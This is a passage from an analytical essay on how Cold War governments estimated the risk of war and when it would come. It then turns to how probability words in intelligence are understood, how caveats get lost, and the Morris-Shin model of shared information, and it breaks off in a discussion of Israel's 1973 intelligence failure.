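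The teams also wrote that Soviet leaders would go to war if they were certain of winning, and might do so if the recovery of Western Europe seemed an intolerable threat. The first reason suggested that Western weakness was dangerous, and the second that Western strength was.

On 14 September the conference's scientific committee estimated that the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union had already tested one in August. President Truman announced the test nearly a month after it took place, as the conference was ending.

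The announcement invalidated the long-range part, because its figures for Soviet atomic production were now far too low. A Canadian naval officer in Washington heard that the Americans had "suppressed" it and that only three copies remained in the city. The British intelligence committee refused to endorse the text. The three countries therefore had no joint estimate for long-range planning. In December a senior Canadian diplomat, Robert MacKay, advised against any firm decision on defence for the next five years.

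Older, less precise papers had done better. The 1946 estimate was that an enemy could build an atomic bomb in three to five years, between 1949 and 1951. In May 1948 the Canadians had declined to give any date because they knew so little about Soviet work. The scientific committee did add an earliest possible date, but that was wrong too. By then the American guess of 1953 had been circulating for at least a year, and three countries had endorsed it.

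The part on 1950 survived, and the three countries' war planners used it that autumn. Through their work it influenced the first plans of the North Atlantic alliance. The other allies did not know this. Canadian officials brought in special security measures to hide the existence of three-power intelligence, because the French in particular might have concluded that a committee of three was running the alliance.

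### From "Imminence of War" to "Current Risks"

Until 1950 the drafters had mostly described what the Soviet Union would do in a war. After North Korea invaded the South that June, Canadian ministers wanted to know whether such a war would happen. In July the intelligence committee wrote the first of a series of papers on the "Imminence of War". *The Most Important Question* (Sayle, 2025) follows the series to 1954.

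The committee finished the first paper in under a week and concluded that Korea had not significantly changed the likelihood of a major war. General Charles Foulkes, then head of the army, warned that driving back the North Koreans would take six divisions, and that sending them would leave the United States with almost no ground troops at home from about September. When the paper reached ministers, Claxton described the risk of war as "slight" and Lester Pearson, the foreign minister, as "somewhat greater than slight". Neither gave a number, so nobody could tell how much their estimates differed. Sherman Kent was about to take up this kind of problem at the CIA.

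The Chiefs of Staff soon asked for another review. This time the committee listed the evidence in two columns. The first covered the size of Soviet forces, their growing numbers of tanks, submarines and bombers, and a series of recent provocations. The second covered the expected signs of a coming war that had not appeared. Soviet army units were still at 70% of their wartime strength, there was no stockpiling in Eastern Europe, and nobody had seen a large call-up of reservists. Colonel Knight, the head of military intelligence, said that without inside information from the communist capitals the analysts could only point out what the enemy was able to do. The Chiefs nevertheless concluded that war was more likely in the next twelve months than it had ever been.

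In December, after China had entered the war, Pearson and Claxton told the Cabinet that "the only safe assumption" was that the period of greatest danger had already begun. The ministers used this planning assumption to speed up rearmament, but readers could easily have taken it for a forecast.

Canadian diplomats were unhappy about who was supplying such assumptions. In January 1951 Robert Ford, who ran the foreign ministry's European division, complained that the defence department kept asking him to contribute to plans for a war in 1951, 1954 or 1957. The plans all began with political assumptions that seemed to him "in many cases to be largely false". Soldiers have to plan for what to do if war comes, as one of his colleagues conceded, but they tend to turn "if" into "when". Ford thought the main Soviet threat was ideological and economic. If the West spent too much on preparing for a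 military attack and too little on aid, the Soviet Union might get what it wanted in Europe and Asia without fighting.

The diplomats could also shape an estimate to suit a purpose. In April 1951 finance ministry officials warned them that the finance minister was about to give a budget speech with too cheerful a view of the world, and suggested a paper stressing that the danger was as great as it had been months earlier. The diplomats wrote one, concluding that the risk of the Soviet Union deliberately starting a war had not changed since December. They then worried that ministers who heard the same warning every few months would stop listening. Pearson sent the paper only to the prime minister, the finance minister and Claxton.

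He also had drafts sent to Canadian embassies, where they were poorly received. Staff in Washington pointed out that the paper was about the imminence of war but did not answer whether war was imminent. Maurice Pope, a former general who was now ambassador in Brussels, thought it read like the work of a ministry of war. He had never heard "a single shred of good evidence" that the Soviet Union meant to start a war.

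### The draft of July 1951

Diplomats and air force intelligence officers wrote the next draft together, using some of these replies. They argued that Soviet leaders knew how much harm a modern war would do them and would rather get their way without one, but might sincerely believe that the West was rearming in order to attack. They also argued that Soviet leaders had probably not decided to fight in the next few months, because they had not begun the last-minute preparations they would need before a general war.

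The version that went to the Chiefs of Staff in July no longer included the points about the cost of war and how Western rearmament might look from Moscow. It still concluded that there was no evidence that war was likely in 1951. The Chiefs sent it back. The head of the army objected to its "air of optimism". The deputy minister of defence, Charles Drury, had the impression from other papers that the danger was then at its greatest. Foulkes, who chaired the meeting, accepted that there was no information suggesting that the Soviet Union intended to start a war in 1951, but said there was equally none suggesting that it did not.

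These two gaps in the evidence are not equally informative, because preparations for an attack leave traces, whereas a decision to stay at peace leaves hardly any. Say analysts put the chance of a war this year at 10%, and would spot the preparations for one seven times in ten. If they see nothing, the chance drops to about 3%. But on the American view in ABCI 15, the Soviet Union could attack without mobilising. Analysts might then spot the preparations only one time in ten, and seeing nothing would lower the chance only to about 9%. So Foulkes's argument was reasonable only if he shared the American view of how much warning there would be, rather than the official Canadian one.

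The redrafted paper came back in September under a new title, "The Current Risks of War", because the diplomats thought the word "imminence" prejudged the answer. It now distinguished between a war that the Soviet Union chose and one that began through miscalculation or a local fight. It no longer included the sentence saying that no available information suggested a Soviet intention to start a war in 1951. Foulkes had said the same thing in July, so the committee did not dispute that the sentence was true. Sayle thinks the Chiefs probably worried that a lower estimate of the risk would slow rearmament.

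The diplomats, by contrast, worried about overstating the danger. Arnold Heeney, the head of the foreign ministry, told the Chiefs that if they made the outlook seem too bleak and nothing happened, their preparations would lose much of their effect. By 1952 his officials believed that exaggerated public statements the year before had already begun to make people underestimate the danger.

In 1952 Dana Wilgress, a former ambassador to Moscow, asked what would have to be true for Soviet leaders to choose a general war, and found two cases. They might feel that they had gained all they could in Europe by other means, but they could still expand in Asia. Or they might become convinced that the United States was about to lead an attack on them, but the Western armies were too weak to hold Europe, let alone march on Moscow. The intelligence committee concluded that the Soviet Union would not deliberately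 start a major war that year, and this time the Chiefs approved the paper.

The argument continued that autumn, when Foulkes insisted that the risk was undiminished as long as Moscow sought world domination. His diplomatic colleagues privately thought this claim was close to deliberate misrepresentation. Heeney remarked that nations seemed to assess the risk of war "to suit their particular circumstances". The Chiefs settled on the statement that, for the purpose of military requirements, the risk had not diminished. This let the armed services keep their planning assumption regardless of the estimate.

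The committee finished the next edition on 4 February 1953, according to Canada Declassified's *The Current Risks of General War* (1953). The edition opened with the conclusion that a deliberate Soviet attack in 1953 was unlikely, though not impossible, and that the main risk was miscalculation. It then described the evidence at length and explained why it was unsatisfactory.

### What agreement gained and what it hid

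By early 1954 the three countries had reached much the same view. The Americans had become more alarmed after war broke out in Korea, and some of their estimates in late 1950 included the possibility that Moscow had already decided on war. By 1952 they too thought a deliberate Soviet attack that year was unlikely. The British reviewed the question in September 1953, after Stalin's death and the first Soviet thermonuclear test. Canada Declassified's *Likelihood of General War with the Soviet Union* (1953) quotes their finding that there was "no reason to alter any of the conclusions".

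No general war came, which fits these judgements but does little to prove them, because most years pass without a great war. The three countries' judgements were also not independent, since much of the Canadian information came from the other two. However, American analysts weighed the conditions that might push the Soviet Union into war against those that deterred it, while the Canadians tried to show that the conditions for war were unlikely to exist. The CIA asked for Canadian papers to check its own. It later criticised its earlier estimates for leaving readers to picture Soviet leaders as "trigger-happy militarists", a mistake that Canadian diplomats had been complaining about since 1946.

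Many Canadian diplomats thought the United States itself could bring on a war, through a rash move in Asia or by convincing Moscow that an attack was coming. Canadian officials never gave the Americans this part of their analysis, though it might have been the most useful to them. In 1952 the drafting staff resisted a paragraph on "war mongering" by Western leaders. Before the paper went to Washington, officials also changed a reference to provocative statements by "service chiefs" to one about "service personnel". From 1953 the committee assumed that the West would act cautiously.

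That is a serious omission in a paper whose main finding was that war would probably start by miscalculation. American readers would have learned how the Soviet Union might misjudge the United States, but very little about what their own country was doing to make that more likely.

### 1954, 1955 or 1957

The allies never settled on one date for the greatest danger, partly because they used dates to mean different things.

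| Who, and when they wrote | Date | What the date marked |
|---|---|---|
| British defence policy paper, 1947 | From 1956 | A more formidable Russian threat |
| ACAI 5, October 1948 | 1953 | Expected first Soviet atomic test |
| ABAI 5, 1948 | 1956–57 | The year chosen for a long-range forecast |
| American policy paper NSC-68, April 1950 | 1954 | A Soviet stock of 200 atomic bombs |
| British intelligence committee, May 1950 | 1955 at the earliest | Soviet readiness for war |
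| Canadian ministers, December 1950 | Already begun | Too few Western forces to spare |

In the National Archives' *Fundamentals of Our Defence Policy* (1947), British officials called Russia the most likely and most formidable threat, "especially from 1956 onwards". That was nine years away, close to the old ten-year period, but unlike the ten years of 1928 it had a fixed starting point. In March 1950 the British intelligence committee's paper *The Likelihood of War with the Soviet Union* (1950) judged that Soviet leaders were unlikely to start a world war deliberately. In May the committee's members noted that their estimates now had the Soviet Union ready for war in 1955 at the earliest, instead of 1956 or 1957. They thought it significant that the date was getting closer.

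The American date came from NSC-68, a strategy paper that State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze wrote for Truman. They based it on how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to seriously damage the United States. They thought 100 bombs would have to reach their targets, and for planning they guessed that 40% to 60% of those sent would do so, which meant the Soviet Union would need about 200. The first two columns below come from the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*. The third shows how many bombs would reach their targets at those rates if the Soviet Union used every bomb it had.

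| By the middle of | Estimated Soviet bombs | Bombs on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| 1951 | 25–40 | 10–24 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| 1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

The last column does not reach 100 until 1954. At 40% accuracy the Soviet Union would need 250 bombs to put 100 on target, and the date would be later. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a proper estimate of accuracy. It calls the date "critical" for planning purposes, and the date marks a Soviet capability, not an intention to attack.

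NSC-68 was also meant to keep its 1954 date from coming true. It warned that the disaster might come that year "on a continuation of our present programs" (reprinted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*), and that a prompt build-up would delay it. The United States did build up, so peace in 1954 cannot show that the date was wrong.

NSC-68 was also meant to persuade. The Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, later wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze disliked that description, but at the time he had wanted "a gospel which lends itself to preaching" (Nitze and Drew 1994, *NSC-68*). The Secretary of Defense was then committed to a budget of at most $13.5 billion. In April 1950 Truman sent the paper back to ask what it would cost, and by December he had endorsed a budget of $48.2 billion. The Korean War had begun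 in between, so the date in NSC-68 cannot explain the whole increase, but officials had a plan ready when the money became available.

When the American and British intelligence committees tried to agree on the danger of war from 1950 to 1954, they disagreed about whether it was rising or falling. The British focused on when the Soviet Union would be strong enough for a long war, and judged that its economy and air defences would not be ready before 1955. The Americans were more concerned with when it would be strongest compared with the West. They expected its lead in the air to shrink after 1952 and its lead in war material to end in 1953, so Soviet leaders might think it better to fight now.

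In their joint paper they warned that Soviet leaders who thought war inevitable might strike while their advantage was greatest. They expected this danger to last until about 1954, when the alliance would have enough forces to withstand a surprise attack. NSC-68 had given the same year as the start of the danger. A planner who had heard only that 1954 was important could not have known whether the danger was expected to begin or end then.

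### Eisenhower's long contest

American officials and journalists came to speak of a "year of maximum danger". Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, rejected the idea of building up forces towards such a year. In a statement of principles for helping allied countries, he said that nobody could forecast the year and moment of greatest danger, so "the only prudent course calls for a steady military buildup". In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (1953), he said that Americans were living "not in an instant of danger, but in an age of danger". TIME's *Age of Danger* took its title from this phrase.

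His other reason was economic. If the allies disrupted their economies by rearming too fast, they would not be able to maintain the forces they had built. On 30 April 1953 he told reporters that military and economic logic had to be "wedded", a statement that opens the chapter *A New Look for National Security*. Chamberlain's Treasury had believed something similar in the 1930s.

In a simplified example, an air force has no modern fighters in mid-1950 and wants 1,200, each of which will last ten years. To have them all by mid-1954, factories must build 300 a year for four years, and then have none to build until the first replacements are due in 1960. If they build a steady 120 a year, the factories never stop, but the air force has only 480 fighters in mid-1954 and doesn't reach 1,200 until 1960. The faster programme is better if the enemy attacks in 1954, but if the danger lasts for decades,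 the steady one is easier to pay for and leaves the country with a working aircraft industry.

A government that stops planning for a set date can slip back into the habits of the Ten Year Rule, under which it was always too early to start rearming. Eisenhower's steady programme avoided this in principle because it required orders every year, but he still had to choose which forces to build. According to the preface of an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986), his "New Look" put striking power, mostly atomic, ahead of balanced conventional forces.

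## How readers use a shared estimate: theory and experiments

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies agreed in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin, "should be considered a serious possibility" before the end of the year. About twenty experts had revised the draft, and the heads of the agencies had approved it. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent put his own at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was surprised, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

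Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all accepted the sentence, what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. He began to wonder whether the Board had really agreed on the office's previous twenty-eight estimates.

Suppose a precaution costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. A ministry that read the sentence the way the most worried Board member did would take the precaution. A ministry that read it the way the least worried member did would not, and both would believe they were following the agreed estimate.

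Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to fix the meaning of such words. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, so they started again by setting five numerical levels. They also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers. He gave up on printing the table of odds in every estimate and nagged his colleagues instead.

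### Which words people agree on

Kent's article appeared in the CIA's journal in 1964, alongside Wark's survey of how officials understood such words, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Wark sent out a list of 41 expressions, and 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers marked the chance that each one conveyed, in steps of ten from 0 to 100. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

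"Probably" passed easily, with 90% of analysts within ten points of their most common answer, 75%, and almost as many policy officers within ten points of theirs, 70%. "Serious possibility" failed. Only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers were near their group's most common answer, and answers ranged from 25% to 95%. Policy officers generally gave lower probabilities than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 80% among policy officers and 90% among analysts.

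Respondents also disagreed about phrases describing time. Asked what "next few years" meant, 19% chose two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. A ministry that needs 48 months to build a bridge, even if it started at once, would finish too late on the first reading but might just finish in time on the last.

Wark's survey was informal, and he acknowledged that people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have replied. If so, the real disagreement would be larger than he found.

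Officials who read estimates also complained about vague language. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) describes how these complaints led the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, to try percentages in January 1976. Its analysts put a probability on the main judgements in selected papers and added a letter for their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers. A majority of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages.

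With a response rate of 17%, the replies are weak evidence of what readers wanted, because enthusiasts were probably the most likely to answer. In a separate 1977 study, researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence, and none mentioned the experiment as an example to follow. The officials who had pushed for percentages left their posts that year, and the practice seems to have died out by about 1980.

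### The British and American scales

Interest revived after American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A commission reported in 2005 that analysts had not adequately explained the assumptions behind their most important judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, now requires them to use a common scale, set out in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current British scale, which Defence Intelligence, Britain's military intelligence service, uses in public updates on the war in Ukraine. The table compares both scales with the ranges from Kent's table.

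| 1964 table | British scale | American scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
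| | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| | Remote chance: 5% or less | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 42% chance of an attack is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale, "unlikely" on the US scale and an "even chance" on NATO's five-step scale. The British scale has no term for a chance of exactly 50%.

The British and American governments both separate likelihood from confidence. Two papers might each give a 15% chance of war, one based on several good sources inside the adversary's government and the other on guesswork. The second estimate is much more likely to change next month. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how well they have examined it and how quickly the situation is changing. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in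 the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

The British government prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than it is. This is a fair objection to a single figure such as "17%", but a weaker one to a range. "Highly unlikely" already means 10% to 20%, and a reader who sees only the words has to look up the range or guess it.

The choice matters most at the bottom of the scale. The bridge described earlier is worth building once the chance of war is above 5%, and at 15% the expected saving is three times its cost. A minister who hears that war is "highly unlikely" may still conclude that the bridge is a waste of money. Kent had also noticed that calling a 30% chance of something terrible "improbable" makes important news sound reassuring.

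### Do numbers help?

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran an online experiment with 1,202 people to compare readers' numerical interpretations of a forecast with the official ranges on NATO's scale. Participants saw the scale and then a forecast about 1,000 civilians caught in a humanitarian crisis. In the forecast, an analyst judged it likely or unlikely that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die). Some participants read the probability only as a word, some only as the matching range, such as 60% to 90%, and some as both.

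Participants who saw numbers, with or without words, came closer to the official meaning on all three measures and distinguished better between "likely" and "unlikely" than those who saw only words. This was true even though some of the participants who saw only words had just seen the full scale with its percentages, so a glossary at the front of a document is a poor substitute for putting the numbers in the sentence.

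David Budescu and colleagues had found much the same in 2009 with sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Giving people access to the panel's table defining its probability words helped less than printing the numerical range next to each word. The team later repeated the result in 24 countries and 17 languages, and a 2019 experiment by Bonnie Wintle and colleagues extended the finding to the American intelligence scale.

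The scoring in the 2019 experiment penalised people for being precise. If the official range for "even chance" is 40% to 60%, someone who answers 45% to 55% has understood the term but would have scored only 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, corrected this and reanalysed the data. Agreement necessarily rose, but the advantage of printing numbers remained. Mandel and Irwin still concluded that intelligence agencies' current methods do not get writers and readers to attach the same meaning to the words.

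It also helps to base a scale on what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built one this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and it worked better than the IPCC's. The British government says it chose its terms and ranges with ordinary readers' understanding in mind.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with the public. Officials who read intelligence every day might do better, although Kent's colleagues, who wrote it every day, did badly. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, thinks analysts seldom consult the scale and calls it restrictive and cumbersome.

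The second of two experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability itself, while the reverse is true of numbers. This may be why "highly unlikely" sounds like advice not to build the bridge. The finding is a good reason for intelligence analysts, who are not supposed to recommend policy, to use numbers. For ministers issuing a planning assumption, the implied recommendation may be an advantage, because they want the ministries to act on the assumption.

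### How the evidence gets left behind

An official who understands an estimate correctly still has to pass it on. In *Organizations* (1958), the American theorists James March and Herbert Simon called it *uncertainty absorption* when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and then passes on the conclusion without the evidence.

In the invented country with the three ministries, for example, the analysts might write that there is a 10% chance of war around the end of 2030, with low confidence. The cabinet office turns this into an instruction to assume war at the end of 2030. The transport ministry tells its engineers that the bridge must open by December 2030, and the engineers put that date in a contract. Nobody has made a mistake, and the contractor doesn't need to know the intelligence behind the date. But if the bridge runs late and someone proposes spending another half a billion to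 save six months, the people discussing it will see a firm date, with nothing to show that it came from a low-confidence estimate.

March and Simon also saw that this process gives whoever writes the summary more influence over everyone who relies on it. People who receive only the conclusion can hardly check it, so they have to decide how far to trust the sender.

Readers often insist on getting the conclusion, too. Kent describes a typical exchange in which a planner asks how many long-range missiles China will have in mid-1970. The analysts say nobody can estimate that. The planner replies that he needs the figures and will get them from someone less expert if he must, so the analysts give in. To stay honest, they avoid the word "estimate" and call the result "intelligence assumptions for planning".

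The analysts once had to draw up tables showing how a country might divide a huge future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They worried that someone would separate the tables from the warnings in the text, so they printed a notice across the tables in red, forbidding anyone to use them without the full cautionary passage. This was a better precaution than putting the explanation in a separate covering memorandum, as Canadian officials had done with their "maximum capability" figures, although a determined official could still copy out the numbers.

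Current rules are meant to keep the reasoning attached to an estimate. ODNI tells analysts to state openly any assumption an argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. PHIA, Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, tells analysts in its standards to distinguish judgements based on information from those based on assumptions alone. But these rules are for intelligence analysts, and a transport ministry can just as easily drop a caveat later, when it copies the date into a budget request.

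### How much weight a shared document gets

Readers may rely too much on a document even when they understand it fully and know exactly how reliable it is. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed this with a model of people who want both to be right and to match one another. They were mainly thinking of investors reacting to central banks, but the model also fits agencies planning for an uncertain date.

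Each agency has two sources: the shared document, which every agency has read, and some evidence of its own that the others cannot see. Both are right on average but contain random errors. The *precision* of a source is one divided by the variance of its error, so a source with a typical error of one year has a precision of 1, and one with a typical error of two years has a precision of 1/4. The document's precision is *a*, and the precision of each agency's own evidence is *b*.

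The agency wants its plan to be close to the true date, and also close to the average of the other agencies' plans. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures the pull towards matching the others. The agency's best plan is then

(1 − *r*) × (its best guess of the true date) + *r* × (its best guess of the average plan).

In this formula, the document is evidence about the true date. It is also evidence about what the other agencies will do, because they have all read it.

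Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *r* is 0.75. An agency that cared only about accuracy would give the document and its own evidence a weight of 0.5 each. But if all the others do that, an agency that wants to match them should give the document 0.69. If the others reason the same way and move to 0.69, it should move to 0.76, and after that to 0.78. The process settles at 0.8. In general, the weight on the document is

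*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

If the document is off by two years, the average plan will be off by 1.6 years, because the agencies' own errors largely cancel out when there are many agencies. If the agencies cared only about accuracy, the average plan would be off by one year.

Each agency in this model reasons carefully, knows that the document may be wrong, and gives it the weight that serves the agency best. The document has an unusually strong influence only because every agency knows that the others have read it.

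The next table shows how this affects the quality of the plans, measured by mean squared error (the average squared distance between a plan and the true date, in years). Each agency's own evidence has a precision of 1, and *r* stays at 0.75.

| Precision of the document | Weight agencies give it | Mean squared error | Weight for accuracy alone | Mean squared error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
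| No document | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A document as precise as the agencies' own evidence reduces the error from 1 to 0.68, though the agencies could have reduced it to 0.5 with the same document. With a precision of 0.25, the document raises the error to 1.25, so the plans would be more accurate without it. The last column shows that even this document contains useful information. The agencies do worse with it only because they give it a weight of 0.5 when the weight should be 0.2.

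(Mean squared error treats a plan that is a year early as no worse than one that is a year late. For a country about to be invaded, the second is obviously worse.)

Morris and Shin also point out that an agency has less reason to pay for good evidence if it will give that evidence a weight of only 0.2. A navy that must plan on the cabinet's date anyway might cut the staff who used to question it. The drafters would then have fewer independent views to draw on when they revise the date.

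### How bad would the document have to be?

The model drew a lot of attention as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but argued that it supported openness. More precision can do harm only if *r* is above 0.5 and the document is much less precise than each reader's own evidence. At *r* = 0.75, where the danger is greatest, this happens only if the document's precision is below one eighth of theirs. The document is worse than no document if its precision is below *b*(2*r* − 1), which is 0.5 in the table. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with far more staff and data than any private forecaster, would be so imprecise.

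His argument is convincing for most ministries. A health ministry knows very little about a neighbouring country's war plans, so even a rough estimate by the intelligence agencies is probably better than any it could produce itself. The case is less clear if ministers choose an assumption with little regard for the people who know most, as the British Cabinet did in 1919.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but added two qualifications. The stronger the pull to match others, the more precise the document has to be. At *r* = 0.95, it must be at least 90% as precise as each agency's own evidence to be better than having no document. They also noted that the original model assumes the errors are independent. If everyone believes the same flawed conventional wisdom, the error in the document will also be in the evidence that agencies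 would use to check it.

They gave an example with two readers whose evidence shares an error. The official source can publish a rough but independent figure, or improve that figure by mixing in information that contains the same error. In one version, mixing cuts the variance of the published figure's error from 1 to 0.5, but raises the mean squared error of the readers' plans from about 0.35 to 0.39, because the figure's errors now coincide with the readers' own. Svensson replied that the result depends on the numbers. If the shared error is only as large in the official's information as in the readers' evidence, mixing reduces the mean squared error of the plans to 0.2.

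This may be the more important warning for governments that share intelligence. A ministry learns little by checking an estimate against its own files if those files came from the agency that produced the estimate.

Everyone in the model also knows how precise the document is, but they may not know this after uncertainty absorption. Suppose the document with a precision of 0.25 has lost its caveats, so the agencies think its precision is 1. They will give it a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the mean squared error will rise from 1.25 to 2.6. In this example, losing the caveats increases the error much more than the pull to conform did while the agencies still knew how imprecise the document was.

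### When agreement is valuable in itself

Morris and Shin assume that matching others has no value for the group as a whole. One agency's gain from being close to the average is another's loss, as in a contest to guess what the other contestants will guess. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed how much depends on this assumption by comparing the pull towards agreement that people feel with the pull that would be best for everyone. In Morris and Shin's model the best pull is zero, so any pull makes people rely too much on the shared signal.

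They also considered investors in a new industry, each of whom earns more if the others invest too. These investors have too little incentive to coordinate, because each ignores the benefit to the rest. More precise public information then always makes them better off, even though it can make total investment more volatile.

Ministries preparing for the same war are more like these investors. Shells are of little use if the bridge that should carry them is five years late, and the transport ministry may not give enough thought to the defence ministry's shells. The government should therefore treat disagreement between plans as harmful in itself. In the model, the variance between the agencies' plans is 1 with no document and 0.25 with the poor one (again with its caveats intact). The poor document raises the mean squared error by 0.25 but reduces disagreement by 0.75, so it is worth having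 if the government cares at least a third as much about disagreement as about error. If the caveats have disappeared, the government would have to care about 1.7 times as much about disagreement as about error.

Agreement within a government is not always useful. Officials may keep to the official date because nobody gets into trouble for being wrong along with everyone else. This incentive to agree is closer to the one in Morris and Shin's contest. Angeletos and Pavan found that where people would make poor choices even with perfect information, better information of any kind can make outcomes worse. An armed service that wants more ships whatever the threat might be an example, since a more credible early date would help it get them.

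The evidence from real data is limited and mixed. Lustenberger and Rossi (2018), in *The Social Value of Information*, tested models with and without a contest on surveys of interest-rate forecasts in many countries. More precise public information about interest rates would have helped in half of the countries. Forecasters are not ministries, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better shared document must improve the outcome.

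How closely ministries should follow a shared date also depends on what they are buying. A bridge, shells and medicines have to be ready together, so the three ministries should follow the document closely. If each is instead building up a fuel reserve that any of them could use, only the total matters. Their separate errors would partly cancel out, while an error in the document would affect all three, so they should follow it less closely. Morris and Shin calculate the best weight to give the document in a case like this. It is 0.25 when there are three ministries and the document is as precise as each one's own evidence.

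## Agreed beliefs about intentions that proved wrong: 1973, 1982 and 2023

Israel's leaders in 1973 had very little evidence of their own to weigh against the shared document, unlike the agencies in Morris and Shin's model. Military Intelligence, part of the army's general staff, was the only body that assessed intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all relied on its assessment. Military Intelligence put the probability of war at "low" until early on the morning of 6 October, Yom Kippur. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon.

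The Agranat Commission (1974), a government inquiry led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, blamed the failure largely on a belief that Israelis call the Concept. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

This belief was reasonable. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and an Egyptian general who hoped to reconquer the whole of Sinai would have wanted a better one before starting. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had settled for a smaller war. His troops only had to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them. Egypt still lacked the aircraft in October 1973, so an analyst who checked the Concept against Egypt's arsenal would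 not have found the error.

The belief that Syria would attack only alongside Egypt was correct, so Military Intelligence should have treated signs of a Syrian attack as evidence that Egypt would attack too. Instead, it reasoned that because Egypt was not ready, the Syrians must be doing something else.

### How the evidence was made to fit

Israeli Military Intelligence received numerous warnings in the last days before the 1973 war. The Egyptian and Syrian armies had deployed along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The research department concluded that the Syrians were there to defend themselves and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had before. Egypt was using an exercise as its cover story. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

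The head of Military Intelligence, Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, had other ways of gathering information that might have settled the matter, but he was too sure of his assessment to use them. He began to doubt it on Friday 5 October, but that day's summary gave a "low" probability of war, and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 on Saturday morning he reported that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, so the army had nine and a half hours to prepare instead of the thirteen and a half it expected.

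Egypt hid its intentions well. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that of 281 Egyptian officers whom Israel captured and questioned, only 18 had known of the plan two days before the attack. A spy among the other 263 could have sincerely told Israel that he was on an exercise. Egypt could not hide its troops, but the analysts explained them away.

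### A promise of warning

Israel had a small regular army and depended on calling up its reserves. Zeira had assured the army that he would always give enough notice of an all-out war for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it. The army had no detailed plan, which NATO's planners would call a branch, for the regular troops to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts by themselves.

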